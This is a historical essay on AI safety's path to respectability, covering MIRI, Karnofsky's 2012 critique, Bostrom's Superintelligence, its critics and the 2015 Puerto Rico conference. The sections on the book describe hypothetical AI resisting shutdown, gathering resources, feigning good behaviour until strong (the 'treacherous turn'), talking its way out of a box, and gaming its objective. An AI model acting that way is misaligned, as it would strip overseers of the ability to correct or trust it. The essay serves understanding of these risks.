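# The story of AI safety's rise to respectability and its milestone events

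## The story of acceptance and the people who tell it

AI safety is a field of research and advocacy aimed at reducing the risks of artificial intelligence, above all the risk that very capable systems escape human control and cause a catastrophe. In the early 2000s, only a few small groups worked on it, and they had close ties to transhumanism, the movement to remake human beings through technology. In May 2023, the heads of the leading AI companies signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. People in the field often explain this change with a story of steady acceptance, marked by five landmark events.

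In its strongest form, the story begins at the turn of the century, when the idea that machines might end human history belonged to futurists. Even Martin Rees, an astronomer who wrote a book on how civilisation might fail, wanted little to do with them. Burden and colleagues (2023) recall in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* that he placed two of the best known "at the very edge (or even beyond) the visionary fringe". Then the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* (2014), and Bill Gates and Elon Musk praised it. In January 2015 a conference in Puerto Rico led to an open letter in favour of safe and beneficial AI, which drew over 8,000 signatures according to Belfield (2020) in *Activism by the AI Community*. The paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) turned the worry into research questions that an ordinary machine-learning researcher could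 take up. In 2017 a second conference, at Asilomar in California, produced a set of principles that several thousand AI researchers signed.

The fifth event is the one-sentence statement of May 2023, which came amid a change in tone. That April, *Facing AI extinction* (Krueger, 2023) described the White House press secretary laughing at a question about whether AI might kill everyone on Earth. According to *AI 14*, an issue of a weekly newsletter by an insider, nobody laughed when a reporter raised the question again at the White House after the statement came out. By the end of the year, 28 countries had signed a declaration on AI safety at Bletchley Park in England.

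In the respectability story, concern about catastrophic risk from AI moved step by step from the fringe to general acceptance. The story is usually told through these five events. Much of its appeal is that each event seems to win over a new group, starting with general readers, followed by established scientists, working engineers, company heads and finally governments.

The story combines several claims. The rise in acceptance is hard to dispute. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, an essay otherwise quite critical of the field, reports that applications to one training programme for safety researchers grew roughly twentyfold over three years. But a sequence of five dates can't show whether acceptance rose steadily or whether these particular events caused the rise.

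### Terms and organisations

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. A tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would count, even if most people survived it. A superintelligence is a system that far exceeds the best human minds in practically every field. Bostrom worded the definition to cover such a system however it is built.

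AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their designers or users intend. Bostrom's standard example is a superintelligent machine told to make as many paperclips as possible. It converts the Earth into a paperclip factory, and it has a reason to resist being switched off, because that would mean fewer paperclips. The machine does this because its makers gave it the wrong goal, not out of malice.

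The AI safety community consists of the researchers, funders, organisations and forums that formed around preventing catastrophe from advanced AI. AI ethics is research and advocacy focused on present harms such as discrimination, surveillance and labour abuse. Effective altruism is a philanthropic movement that tries to do the most good per unit of resources. It began with malaria nets and deworming programmes and later became the main funder of AI safety work.

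A handful of organisations recur in every version of the history:

- The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky founded with Brian and Sabine Atkins.
- The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which Bostrom founded in 2005, studied threats to humanity's long-term prospects.
- LessWrong is a web forum that grew out of Yudkowsky's essays and became the community's main place of discussion.
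- The Future of Life Institute, which the physicist Max Tegmark and four others set up in 2014, organised both the Puerto Rico and the Asilomar conferences.
- OpenAI (2015) and Anthropic (2021) build the most capable AI systems, and the founders of both companies gave safety as a reason for starting them.
- The Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley is the work of Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and co-author of a standard AI textbook, who founded it in 2016.
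- Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is the largest funder with roots in effective altruism; by Transformer's count it has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024. It is also Transformer's own main funder.
- The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published the 2023 statement.

### How insiders tell it

Burden and colleagues give the fullest scholarly version. In their chapter, they promise to show what they call AI existential safety "maturing from pure speculation into a rigorous, academic discipline". They divide the history into eras. Until about 2000, mathematicians and futurists speculated about the subject. In the 2000s, Yudkowsky and Bostrom brought in decision theory, asking what an advanced AI would do as an agent that maximises expected value. The modern era starts shortly after *Superintelligence*, when the field gained money and talent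 and researchers began to run experiments.

Burden and colleagues write that the book's publicity "may have contributed" to the growth of research and funding. They give at least as much credit to the deep learning revolution, the leap in neural network performance that began in 2012. That leap wasn't an event in the history of AI safety, and it would have drawn attention to AI even if the Puerto Rico meeting had never happened.

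The claim about an academic discipline is weaker than the rest. The chapter documents real growth in methods, including research agendas, forecasting models, and benchmarks such as AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of toy environments in which standard learning algorithms performed very poorly on safety problems. But at least nine of its notes link to posts on the Alignment Forum, a selective offshoot of LessWrong, and its closing pages put the number of people working on the subject at "only hundreds". Transformer describes nearly the opposite movement, in which researchers worried about existential risk built their own ecosystem of funders, training programmes and forums outside the universities, and most academics regarded them as "very fringe" until quite recently. The two accounts are compatible if the field acquired techniques and money well before academic standing.

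Belfield wrote his paper at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, so he too is an insider. He calls the Puerto Rico conference "a landmark event" for the beneficial and safe development of AI, and he credits the activism of 2015 with shaping the terms of later debate, including national ethical principles and strategies. He explains how researchers succeeded by borrowing the idea of an epistemic community, a network of people with recognised expertise, shared beliefs about their domain and shared standards of evidence, who claim authority on a policy question. According to the theory, such networks are most successful when the issue is new and uncertain, experts have access to decision-makers, and they step in before positions are fixed. He judged in 2020 that these conditions held but that the "window of influence may be shrinking".

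Belfield's paper, however, only weakly supports the respectability story. His "AI community" includes campaigners against autonomous weapons, the Google employees who opposed a Pentagon contract, and AI ethics groups such as the Algorithmic Justice League. He describes researchers learning to act politically on many issues. Acceptance of extinction risk is not really his subject, so his phrase "landmark event" is not evidence of it.

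*Timeline of AI safety*, a long chronology on Issa Rice's collection of timelines, sets out the step-by-step version of the story most explicitly. Its heading for 2013 to 2022 is "Mainstreaming of AI safety, separation from transhumanism", but it describes a steady climb in only three of those years. AI safety gets "more mainstream attention" in the highlights for 2014 and "continues to get more mainstream" in those for 2015 and 2016. The entry for 2017 has dismissive remarks from Mark Zuckerberg, and those for the following years consist largely of grants, new organisations and new language models.

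Members of the community also tell the story for practical purposes. *Lessons for building up a cause*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, looks for lessons that other causes, such as wild animal welfare, could use. It names 2015 as the year when AI researchers, industry and the media began to take AI alignment seriously; Nate Soares of MIRI had made a similar point in an essay written that same year. The post argues that the "popular history" wrongly treats this as a lucky tipping point, and that a decade of deliberate work deserves more credit. Part of its evidence is that four of the five founders of the Future of Life Institute were alumni of the Center for Applied Rationality, which came out of LessWrong. Someone looking for lessons to apply elsewhere has a reason to conclude that planning worked, and the post doesn't consider how much of the change deep learning would have brought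 about anyway.

Insiders agree much more about whether AI safety gained acceptance than about when. That post dates the change to 2015. David Krueger, an AI professor who says he initiated the 2023 statement, writes in his memoir *Diary of a doomer* that the real change among researchers came in 2021 and 2022. In *Why Worry?*, the editors of the magazine Asterisk wrote in 2023 that as late as that January they had expected to struggle to convince "anyone outside of a small community of professional worriers". This suggests that acceptance was still far from complete in 2015.

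### Ten histories against five events

If a list of milestones is standard, it should appear in histories written by different people, so the table below compares ten accounts with the list. An account qualifies if its author belongs to the AI safety community or sympathizes with its aims, and if it covers developments over several years rather than a single event. Besides the works already introduced, four others qualify. Richard Ngo's *What just happened* (2026) is a critical retrospective by a former DeepMind researcher. *Historical Roots (1950–2015)* is an online primer that traces AI safety back to the engineering of safe industrial systems. *History of AI Safety* is an anonymous wiki page, useful as an example of how the story is told but not as a source of facts. *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* is an explainer for newcomers.

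"Yes" means the account mentions the event by name, or by author and year, in the stretch given in the second column. Reference lists do not count. "Unnamed" means the account mentions Future of Life Institute conferences without saying which. A dash means the event falls outside that stretch, so nobody would expect to find it there.

| Account | Stretch compared | *Superintelligence*, 2014 | Puerto Rico, 2015 | *Concrete Problems*, 2016 | Asilomar, 2017 | Statement, 2023 |
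|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burden and colleagues | Whole chapter; sources run to 2022 | Yes | No | No | No | – |
| Belfield | Survey of 2013–2019 | No | Yes | No | Yes | – |
| *Timeline of AI safety* | Yearly highlights, 2013–2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Transformer | Whole essay | No | No | No | No | No |
| Ngo | Early outreach, to the founding of OpenAI | Yes | Unnamed | – | – | – |
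| *Lessons for building up a cause* | Narrative to 2015 | Yes | Unnamed | – | – | – |
| *Historical Roots* | Timeline, 1950–2016 | Yes | No | Yes | – | – |
| *History of AI Safety* | Event table to 2016 | Yes | No | Yes | – | – |
| *Diary of a doomer* | Part 3, 2020–2023 | – | – | – | – | Yes |
| *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* | Letters from 2017 on | – | – | – | Yes | Yes |

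Only *Superintelligence* appears in nearly all the accounts, with six of the eight that cover its year mentioning it. The two exceptions are Belfield and Transformer. Belfield writes about collective action by AI researchers, which excludes a philosopher's book. Transformer instead mentions Bostrom for a 2003 paper that set out the paperclip example, then skips both conferences and moves to Russell's Berkeley centre. Bostrom himself therefore appears in seven of the eight.

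Surprisingly, only two of the eight accounts mention the Puerto Rico conference by name, though two more refer loosely to Future of Life Institute conferences. *Lessons for building up a cause* puts the conference a month after the book, but the gap was about half a year. The founding of OpenAI isn't on the standard list, but it appears in four of the eight accounts (Belfield, the *Timeline*, Ngo and the wiki page), so by a simple count it has a better claim to a place there than Puerto Rico.

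*Concrete Problems* appears in three of the six accounts that could have mentioned it, Asilomar in three of five, and the 2023 statement in two of four. These numbers are too small to rank the events. The statement's two mentions also come from the man who says he initiated it and from a catalogue of open letters, where its inclusion was almost certain. The *Timeline*'s highlights for 2023 instead feature an earlier open letter, in which the Future of Life Institute called for a pause in AI development.

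Which milestones an account includes depends partly on its writer's interests. The primer and the wiki page, which lean towards technical work, include the book and the paper but not Puerto Rico. Belfield, who is interested in politics, includes both conferences and neither publication. Only the *Timeline*, which tries to cover everything, has four of the five, and no account has them all. Insiders nearly always include Bostrom but vary in their other choices, so "the standard list" is a fair name for the pool they draw from, but not for a fixed canon.

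### Whig history

A story of this kind risks becoming what historians call Whig history. *The Whig Interpretation of History* (1931), by the Cambridge historian Herbert Butterfield, criticised English writers who told their country's past as a march towards the liberties of their own day. They sided with the Protestants and the Whigs, the party they associated with parliamentary freedom, and divided historical figures into those who had helped progress and those who had hindered it. The term now covers any history written as progress towards the present. Such a history includes what led to the current outcome and leaves out the rest, so it can mislead even if every sentence is accurate. Butterfield thought the danger grew with abridgement, because an author who has to cut tends to cut whatever seems to have led nowhere.

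Five events in nine years is a very selective history. Any short history must leave most things out, and the omissions are misleading only if the missing setbacks and dead ends would change the picture. Ngo tells much of the same history as a decline, in which the field lost its clarity of thought by pursuing prestigious allies. An account of decline can choose past events to fit the present just as easily as an account of triumph can.

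## From the Singularity Institute to Bostrom's Superintelligence, 2000–2014

The standard list of milestones starts in 2014, so accounts usually treat the earlier years as a contrast to the field's later respectability and focus on a small institute of doubtful reputation. This is mostly fair, but it leaves out several attempts by well-placed scientists to address AI safety, one of which ended in a polite dismissal.

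### The institute and its reputation

The Singularity Institute took its name from the "singularity", a hypothetical point at which technological progress becomes too fast for humans to comprehend. In its tax filings from 2000 to 2006, which *Timeline of AI safety* quotes, the institute gave its purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". "Friendly" was Yudkowsky's word for an AI that acts, on the whole, for humanity's benefit. The institute later turned to the dangers of such machines, though Burden and colleagues could not establish exactly when. Yudkowsky regards most of what he wrote before 2002 as obsolete.

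Many people discovered the institute through two side projects. One was the Singularity Summit, a conference it ran from 2006, where futurists and technology investors spoke. The other was LessWrong, whose founding essays Yudkowsky had first posted on Overcoming Bias, a blog that the economist Robin Hanson had started. Both sites were mostly about how to reason well, with AI as one topic among many. The institute's staff also split their time among many projects. In February 2011 the charity evaluator GiveWell asked for a list of everything the institute was doing. The first item in GiveWell's published notes (2011) is a plan to assemble a panel of experts on subjects such as diet and nutrition.

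Even some people who took the ideas seriously didn't like to bring them up. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* describes discovering Bostrom and Yudkowsky in 2006, finding them more credible than the futurist Ray Kurzweil, and still being embarrassed to mention them. On its blog, GiveWell (2010) called it a shame that many people laughed off discussion of AI's risks, but said the Singularity Institute was not a strong opportunity for a donor to do good.

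The institute did have defenders, including Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and one of the institute's major donors. He argued its case in an exchange with GiveWell co-founder Holden Karnofsky, which GiveWell (2011) also published. Tallinn cited a Google researcher who had urged AI developers to listen to Yudkowsky "even if it's annoying to admit that he's right".

### Karnofsky's critique

On 11 May 2012 Karnofsky set out his objections to the institute on LessWrong, a forum closely tied to it. Karnofsky (2012) considered reducing extinction risk a promising cause for philanthropy and said he greatly enjoyed Yudkowsky's writing. But he advised donors not to fund the institute, partly because he thought its approach, if it had any effect, would make a catastrophe more likely.

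Karnofsky had three objections to the argument itself. The first was to the plan to design a Friendly AI in advance. Even if the institute built a superintelligence with a goal it had proved safe, and a hundred of the best-qualified people in the world had checked the proof, he put the chance of disaster on switching it on at above 90 per cent, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way. He borrowed a comparison with cryptography, where after decades of practice researchers still find errors in security proofs or in the definitions of security they rely on.

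His second objection was that the institute ignored the difference between a tool and an agent. Google Maps, a tool, scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the user decides whether to take it. An agent would run the same calculation and then act on the result. Since nearly all software worked as a tool, Karnofsky saw no reason for the institute's writers to assume that advanced AI would be an agent. His third objection was that the institute's scenario required a sudden jump to general intelligence. If specialised systems transformed the world first, theories of Friendliness written beforehand would probably be irrelevant.

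Karnofsky was harsher about the organisation itself. Someone had stolen $118,803 from the institute in 2009, more than a fifth of that year's budget of $541,080, and he had found no satisfactory public account of it. He saw few publications and a staff busy with LessWrong and "rationality training", and he could find no evidence for their belief that they reasoned better than others. The institute also lacked impressive endorsements. Supporters named Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel, but neither had endorsed its specific views on the record, and as far as Karnofsky could tell, both disagreed with those views.

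The institute barely disputed Karnofsky's complaints about its past competence. Luke Muehlhauser, its new director, had read a draft of Karnofsky's post, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, and accepted them. In the comments, Muehlhauser recalled that when he phoned the institute's advisers after his appointment, most told him nobody there had ever asked for their advice. Yudkowsky wrote that he had lacked the ability to run the organisation and had known it.

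The tool argument met more resistance. One commenter, a system administrator, said that his own programs started by answering a question, and once they did so reliably he let them act without asking him. By 2016 Karnofsky had moved in this direction too. He wrote that progress in reinforcement learning, which trains systems by rewarding successful behaviour, had persuaded him that an effective agent might be easier to build than an effective tool.

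The critique is good evidence of the institute's standing because its author wanted the subject to do well. *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years*, his later account published by Open Philanthropy, explains that the lack of endorsements had influenced him most. So many people found the institute's views "wacky" that he assumed qualified experts knew what was wrong with them and hadn't bothered to say so.

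### What the experts had said

In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher and then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), convened a panel of experts on the long-term future of AI. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, among them Tom Dietterich, Oren Etzioni, Sebastian Thrun and Andrew Ng, who later became known for comparing fear of AI with worry about overpopulation on Mars. After several months of discussion by email and phone, they met at Asilomar at the end of February 2009. The organisers liked the parallel with 1975, when molecular biologists had met there to consider the dangers of recombinant DNA. The 2017 Asilomar meeting, which appears on the standard list of milestones, was the second one there on AI.

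The interim report *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) recorded the panel's "overall skepticism" about both large-scale loss of control and an intelligence explosion, the runaway process in which machines design ever more intelligent machines. The subgroup on these questions suggested explaining to the public how unlikely such outcomes were and returning attention to shorter-term challenges. This calm came partly from the state of the field. AI researchers openly described their own progress as somewhat disappointing, whereas the biologists of 1975 had met during a moratorium, with a powerful new technique already in use.

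The panel wanted more research on how to understand and verify the behaviour of complex systems, so its report wasn't a flat rejection. Some members also wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" so that people could study how likely one was. *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014) traces the study, a long-running review of AI's effects on society, back to the panel.

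The respectability story understandably leaves out this meeting, because eminent scientists took up the question five years before *Superintelligence* and were not persuaded. Still, the interim report offers almost no argument for the low probability it announces, apart from the slow pace of the field. Karnofsky got a similar impression from the people working in AI whom he began meeting after he moved to San Francisco in 2013. Most seemed uninterested in the subject, or afraid of looking unserious, without having concrete reasons for dismissing it.

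Other scientists were more receptive. In 2012 the philosopher Huw Price, Tallinn and Martin Rees founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. Rees, an astronomer, had once placed the prophets of the singularity beyond the visionary fringe. The respectable and disreputable wings of the field were closely connected through Tallinn, whom Open Philanthropy describes as a major donor to MIRI who went on to co-found both the Cambridge centre and the Future of Life Institute.

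Stuart Russell began to speak publicly about the risk in 2013, at a panel during IJCAI, one of the main international AI conferences. In April 2014 he published an article with the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Nobel laureate Frank Wilczek. They wrote that the long-term impact of AI depends on "whether it can be controlled at all". Hawking's fame brought the article worldwide attention, but Russell was the only one of the four who worked on AI. Some machine learning researchers still dismissed him as a representative of "good old-fashioned AI", the older approaches that neural networks had recently displaced.

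### The argument of *Superintelligence*

Bostrom's book came out in the summer of 2014, a few months after that article. Its argument follows the order of its subtitle, *Paths, Dangers, Strategies*.

Bostrom begins with how an intellect far beyond a human's might arise. Engineers could write an AI, copy a human brain in software, improve human brains genetically, connect brains to computers, or link many minds in a network. He thinks AI is the route most likely to get there first. Few readers disputed this survey, which was the least original part of the book because futurists had already discussed every route.

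The next step is speed. The statistician I. J. Good had argued in 1965 that a machine better than humans at designing machines would design a still better one, and so on. Bostrom turned this into a simple equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the quality-weighted effort spent on improving the system, and recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement. If a human team supplies constant effort and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows at a constant rate. Once the system does most of the work of improving itself, the effort rises in proportion to its intelligence, and growth becomes exponential. If the effort rises faster than that, intelligence would reach infinity in a finite time. In one of Bostrom's examples this happens after 18 months, though he adds that physical limits would slow the process before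 then. From such arguments he concludes that the transition from roughly human to vastly superhuman intelligence would probably be fast, leaving little time to correct mistakes.

Bostrom argues that a machine this intelligent would not necessarily be wise. Under his orthogonality thesis, more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. He defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, so a system could be highly intelligent without having humane goals. He had defended the thesis two years earlier in *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012), together with the claim that comes next in the book.

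That claim, the convergence of instrumental goals, is that systems with very different final goals would tend to protect themselves, guard their goals against alteration and gather resources. The paperclip machine's reason to resist being switched off applies to almost any goal, and nearly every goal is easier to reach with more computers and raw materials. The physicist and computer scientist Steve Omohundro had made this case before Bostrom, in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He calls these tendencies "drives" and says that advanced systems of any design will have them unless someone explicitly counteracts them.

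Together these steps make the case for danger. The first superintelligence might quickly become more powerful than everyone else combined. Its goal could be almost anything, and most goals would give it reasons to resist correction and to take resources that people need.

Bostrom calls the challenge of preventing this the control problem. He divides the answers into limiting what the system can do and shaping its goals. Confinement is one way to limit the system, but Yudkowsky had already tried to show its weakness in role-plays where he played an AI in a sealed box and talked by text with a human gatekeeper. The *Timeline* lists three of these between 2002 and 2005, and in each the gatekeeper let the AI out. Good behaviour under observation also proves little, because a system with bad goals has reason to cooperate until it is strong enough to stop. Bostrom named this strategy the treacherous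 turn.

Attempts to shape what the system wants risk what Bostrom calls perverse instantiation, where the machine does what its makers asked in a way they never intended. Even a machine told to make exactly one million paperclips may use up the planet checking its count, because it can never be wholly certain the count is right. Bostrom prefers methods that let the machine learn human values instead of giving it a list. One candidate was Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", under which the AI would do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster.

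Very little of this was new to readers of LessWrong. Bostrom introduced the paperclip machine in 2003 in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, where he also wrote that superintelligence would be the most important invention ever made. *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2011), a draft chapter he wrote with Yudkowsky for a Cambridge handbook, devotes a section to keeping AI safe as it approaches human intelligence.

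### What Oxford added

*Superintelligence* changed who was making the argument and the form it took. Bostrom had the standing of an Oxford professor, and Oxford University Press published the book. (His standing later weakened. A racist email he had sent in 1996 resurfaced in 2023, and Oxford closed his Future of Humanity Institute a year later.) Until then, anyone who wanted to learn the argument had to piece it together from conference papers and hundreds of blog posts. *Superintelligence* put it in one book with footnotes and an index, which scholars could cite instead of posts on LessWrong, a site they would have had to explain.

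People used Bostrom's *Superintelligence* as an introduction to the subject. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* recommends it to readers who want to get up to speed. The book also reached other fields. In *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2018), a contribution to a debate about economic growth in the *Journal of Cleaner Production*, the ecologist Pueyo refers readers to Bostrom for a thorough understanding of the discussion. Pueyo admits that superintelligence might sound fanciful, then points to the recognised scholars, industry leaders and institutes at Oxford and Cambridge that had endorsed or studied the idea.

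Pueyo also disagreed with Bostrom, which was easier with a book to cite. He argued that the whole debate treated a hostile superintelligence as a technical failure and never questioned the economic system in which companies would build it. In his thought experiment, engineers have solved goal alignment, but competition still favours the firms that grow fastest, until the economy no longer serves human needs.

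### Praise and criticism

In August 2014 Elon Musk told his Twitter followers that Bostrom's *Superintelligence* was worth reading and that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. That October he compared work on AI to "summoning the demon". Bill Gates's praise appeared on the book's back cover. In *Taking Superintelligence Seriously*, a favourable review, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage mentions both men and complains that people widely misrepresented their views and Bostrom's. *Machine Smart*, a review in *Issues in Science and Technology*, found erudition on every page of the book.

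AI researchers received *Superintelligence* much less warmly. Many dismissed the book as philosophy, and the best-known figures in deep learning, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, all played down the danger at the time. The most careful hostile review was *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (Davis, 2014), by Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University. Davis calls the opening chapters the best survey of their material he had seen, but criticizes nearly everything that follows.

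Davis first criticizes the idea of intelligence as a single quantity that can grow without limit. He points out that a machine running ten times faster can do only what the slower one could do in ten times the time. He also doubts that more intelligence must bring correspondingly more power. Bostrom compares a superintelligence facing humans to a man facing a mouse, but perhaps a better comparison is an elephant facing a mouse, since the elephant has a far larger brain but doesn't rule the mouse.

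Davis's other main objection is that Bostrom treats intelligence as more or less easy to build and morality as nearly impossible. Davis argues that a machine would have to understand what people consider right in order to manipulate them, and he asks why it should then be so hard to make the machine comply with those standards. He suggests choosing a group of admirable people, all dead so that the machine can't tamper with their opinions, and forbidding it to do anything they would have seriously disapproved of. He also proposes an emergency off switch that the machine can't reach.

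The institute, by then called MIRI, replied in February 2015 with *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, which counts the review among the more substantive critiques of MIRI's assumptions but says that Davis overstates Bostrom's claims. Bostrom had labelled his equations as illustrations and had noted that intelligence could have many dimensions. A second reply, *Comments on Ernest Davis's comments on Bostrom's Superintelligence*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, judged that Davis had not significantly misrepresented the book. MIRI also calculates that a community of artificial scientists thinking a million times faster than humans would get through about 115 years of intellectual work in an hour. This is a good answer to the remark that speed only saves time, though MIRI concedes that thinking fast helps less if the next discovery requires building a particle accelerator first.

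On morality, MIRI replies that a machine could understand human values without adopting them, much as a person can understand a stranger's motives without sharing them. Engineers can also tell whether a vision system is improving far more easily than whether a moral one is. Davis was arguably right about whether machines could understand human values, since language models trained on ordinary text turned out to describe common moral judgements quite fluently, with no special theory of ethics behind them. But the control problem lies in whether a machine that understands those values would also comply with them, and Davis's remark that "it is hard to see what is the technical difficulty" offers little argument on that question.

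The off switch has a similar weakness. Burden and colleagues describe an analysis by Nate Soares and others of how a score-maximising system would treat such a switch. The system will try to prevent shutdown if being shut down scores too low, and will try to provoke its overseers into pressing the button if it scores too high. If the system is exactly indifferent, it has an incentive to gamble, since it loses nothing by failing. Hiding the hardware, as Davis proposes, doesn't remove any of these incentives.

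Davis's review was hostile, but he was open to a stricter policy than many of Bostrom's admirers were. He had no objection to rules that would stop AI research far short of human intelligence, and he thought the idea well worth discussing. He didn't expect such rules to affect anyone's work in the foreseeable future.

### Whether the book caused the shift

The book can't have caused what came before it. Russell's first warnings, the centre at Cambridge and the article with Hawking all predate it.

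Among AI researchers, the success of their own methods probably mattered more. Bart Selman, who had co-chaired the AAAI panel, reported about five years later that sentiment had changed in a good fraction of the field. His slides, *Intelligence Explosion*, attribute the change mainly to machine perception, which had finally begun to work after more than fifty years. He also cites the unexpected success of deep learning and unprecedented commercial interest. He doesn't mention *Superintelligence*. This is only one man's account, but he had heard the sceptics of 2009 at first hand, and the developments he cites would undo scepticism based on slow progress.

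The best evidence for the book's influence comes from Karnofsky. He had skimmed it before publication, found its message very similar to MIRI's, though stated more clearly and carefully, and expected AI researchers to ignore it or pan it. The positive attention amazed him. Russell agreed that the problem was real, the published criticisms struck Karnofsky as weak, and none of the AI researchers he read used his own argument about tools. *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky, 2016) lists the book's reception and reports from the Puerto Rico conference among the things that changed his view. His case is close to a natural experiment because he met much the same argument twice, and the main difference was the messenger.

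Bostrom's *Superintelligence* probably sped up a change of mind that Karnofsky had already begun. His team had started looking into AI risk in January 2014, and in June he wrote that his best guess was that the field's inaction was not justified. He also counts advances in deep learning over the same period as a reason for the change.

2014 is a reasonable date for when AI safety became respectable, but Bostrom's *Superintelligence* was only one of several causes. Deep learning gave researchers a reason to think that powerful AI might arrive, and newspapers wrote about it because of Hawking and Musk. *Superintelligence* supplied the argument that people used once they were interested. It seems to have persuaded few AI researchers directly, but the people it did persuade included Karnofsky, who was by then in a position to steer what became the field's largest source of money.

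## The Puerto Rico conference and its open letter, 2015

The reports that helped change Karnofsky's mind came from a conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges", which the Future of Life Institute held from 2 to 5 January 2015. The institute was less than a year old and run almost entirely by volunteers. Jaan Tallinn alone paid for the event, according to the institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016). The institute spent $2.9 million in 2015, 5 per cent of it on conferences, so this one seems to have cost at most about $145,000, unless some of the bills were paid in 2014.

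### Who came and what they discussed

The Future of Life Institute's web page *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) is the fullest public record of the meeting, and includes a group photograph with 79 names in the caption. The academics included Stuart Russell, Bart Selman, Tom Dietterich (then president of AAAI) and Francesca Rossi (president of IJCAI). Those from industry included the three founders of DeepMind, a London laboratory that Google had bought a year earlier, and Ilya Sutskever, a researcher at Google. Economists, lawyers and philosophers also attended. Bostrom came with several Oxford colleagues, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares came from MIRI, and Elon Musk gave a talk. Hinton, Bengio, LeCun and Andrew Ng aren't in the photograph.

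The eleven members of the scientific organising committee included the DeepMind founders and both chairs of the sceptical AAAI panel of 2009, Horvitz and Selman, but not Bostrom or Yudkowsky. A hesitant AI researcher would have seen mostly colleagues on the list.

The programme was broad too. Superintelligence got one three-hour session out of five, plus some of Russell's overview. Saturday began with overview talks on law, economics, the path to human-level AI and the long-term future, and ended with a session on jobs and growth. On Sunday morning the speakers discussed when human-level AI might arrive, and the organisers asked them to leave ethics and the machines' goals until later. Bostrom, Selman, Tallinn and Musk spoke at the late-afternoon session, "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", and Yudkowsky and the novelist Vernor Vinge, who had popularised the idea of the singularity,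 were on the panel. Monday morning was for law and ethics.

### The Chatham House rule

The organisers admitted no journalists. *Slides online from The Future of AI*, a LessWrong post from the time, noted that they also kept the conference private until it was over. Participants were under the Chatham House rule, which in its usual form lets people repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it or who else was there.

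The Future of Life Institute published the names of everyone at the Puerto Rico conference and promised that "nobody's talks or statements will be shared without their permission". Historians therefore know who attended but very little of what they said to each other. The institute's page links to slides for 13 of the 17 talks, but not for Musk's or Hassabis's. For the panel discussions, where disagreement was most likely to come out, historians have to rely on what participants chose to write afterwards.

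Most of the participants who wrote about the meeting soon afterwards had helped to organise it or worked for institutes that stood to gain from it. Participants who left unconvinced could say so, but under the institute's version of the rule they couldn't report the arguments that hadn't persuaded them. Howie Lempel, Karnofsky's colleague at Open Philanthropy, is in the photograph, so Karnofsky could ask him about the meeting.

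### What the letter asked for

The Future of Life Institute released its open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, on 11 January 2015. Russell, Tegmark and Daniel Dewey wrote the first draft, according to Dewey's employer, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. The four-paragraph letter says that AI is advancing steadily and might help to end disease and poverty, and it calls for research on how to get the benefits "while avoiding potential pitfalls". Its one recommendation is for more work on making AI "robust and beneficial", which it explains as "our AI systems must do what we want them to do".

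The letter doesn't contain the words "risk", "danger", "extinction", "superintelligence" or "safety". Its phrase about systems doing what we want is close to a definition of AI alignment, but it also describes what any engineer wants from a product.

Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, gave the details in a paper that accompanied the letter and shares its title. They begin with unemployment and inequality, then turn to liability for self-driving cars, autonomous weapons and privacy. Only after that do they reach computer science, which they divide into four problems:

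- Verification means proving that a system has the properties its designers specified.
- Validity means making sure that a system which meets its specification doesn't also do something unwanted.
- Security means stopping outsiders from manipulating the system.
- Control means keeping people able to correct a system once it is running.

The difference between verification and validity is the most important part of the paper for AI safety. A proof about an AI system has the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". Such a proof can be correct and still not protect anyone, because φ may be false or ψ may be the wrong thing to ask for. In the paper's example, a designer tells a robot vacuum cleaner to clean up as much dirt as possible, so it repeatedly dumps the dirt from its container onto the floor and cleans it up again. The designer should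 have asked for a clean floor. Bostrom's paperclip story involves the same mistake, but the vacuum cleaner example is modest enough for computer scientists to discuss without embarrassment.

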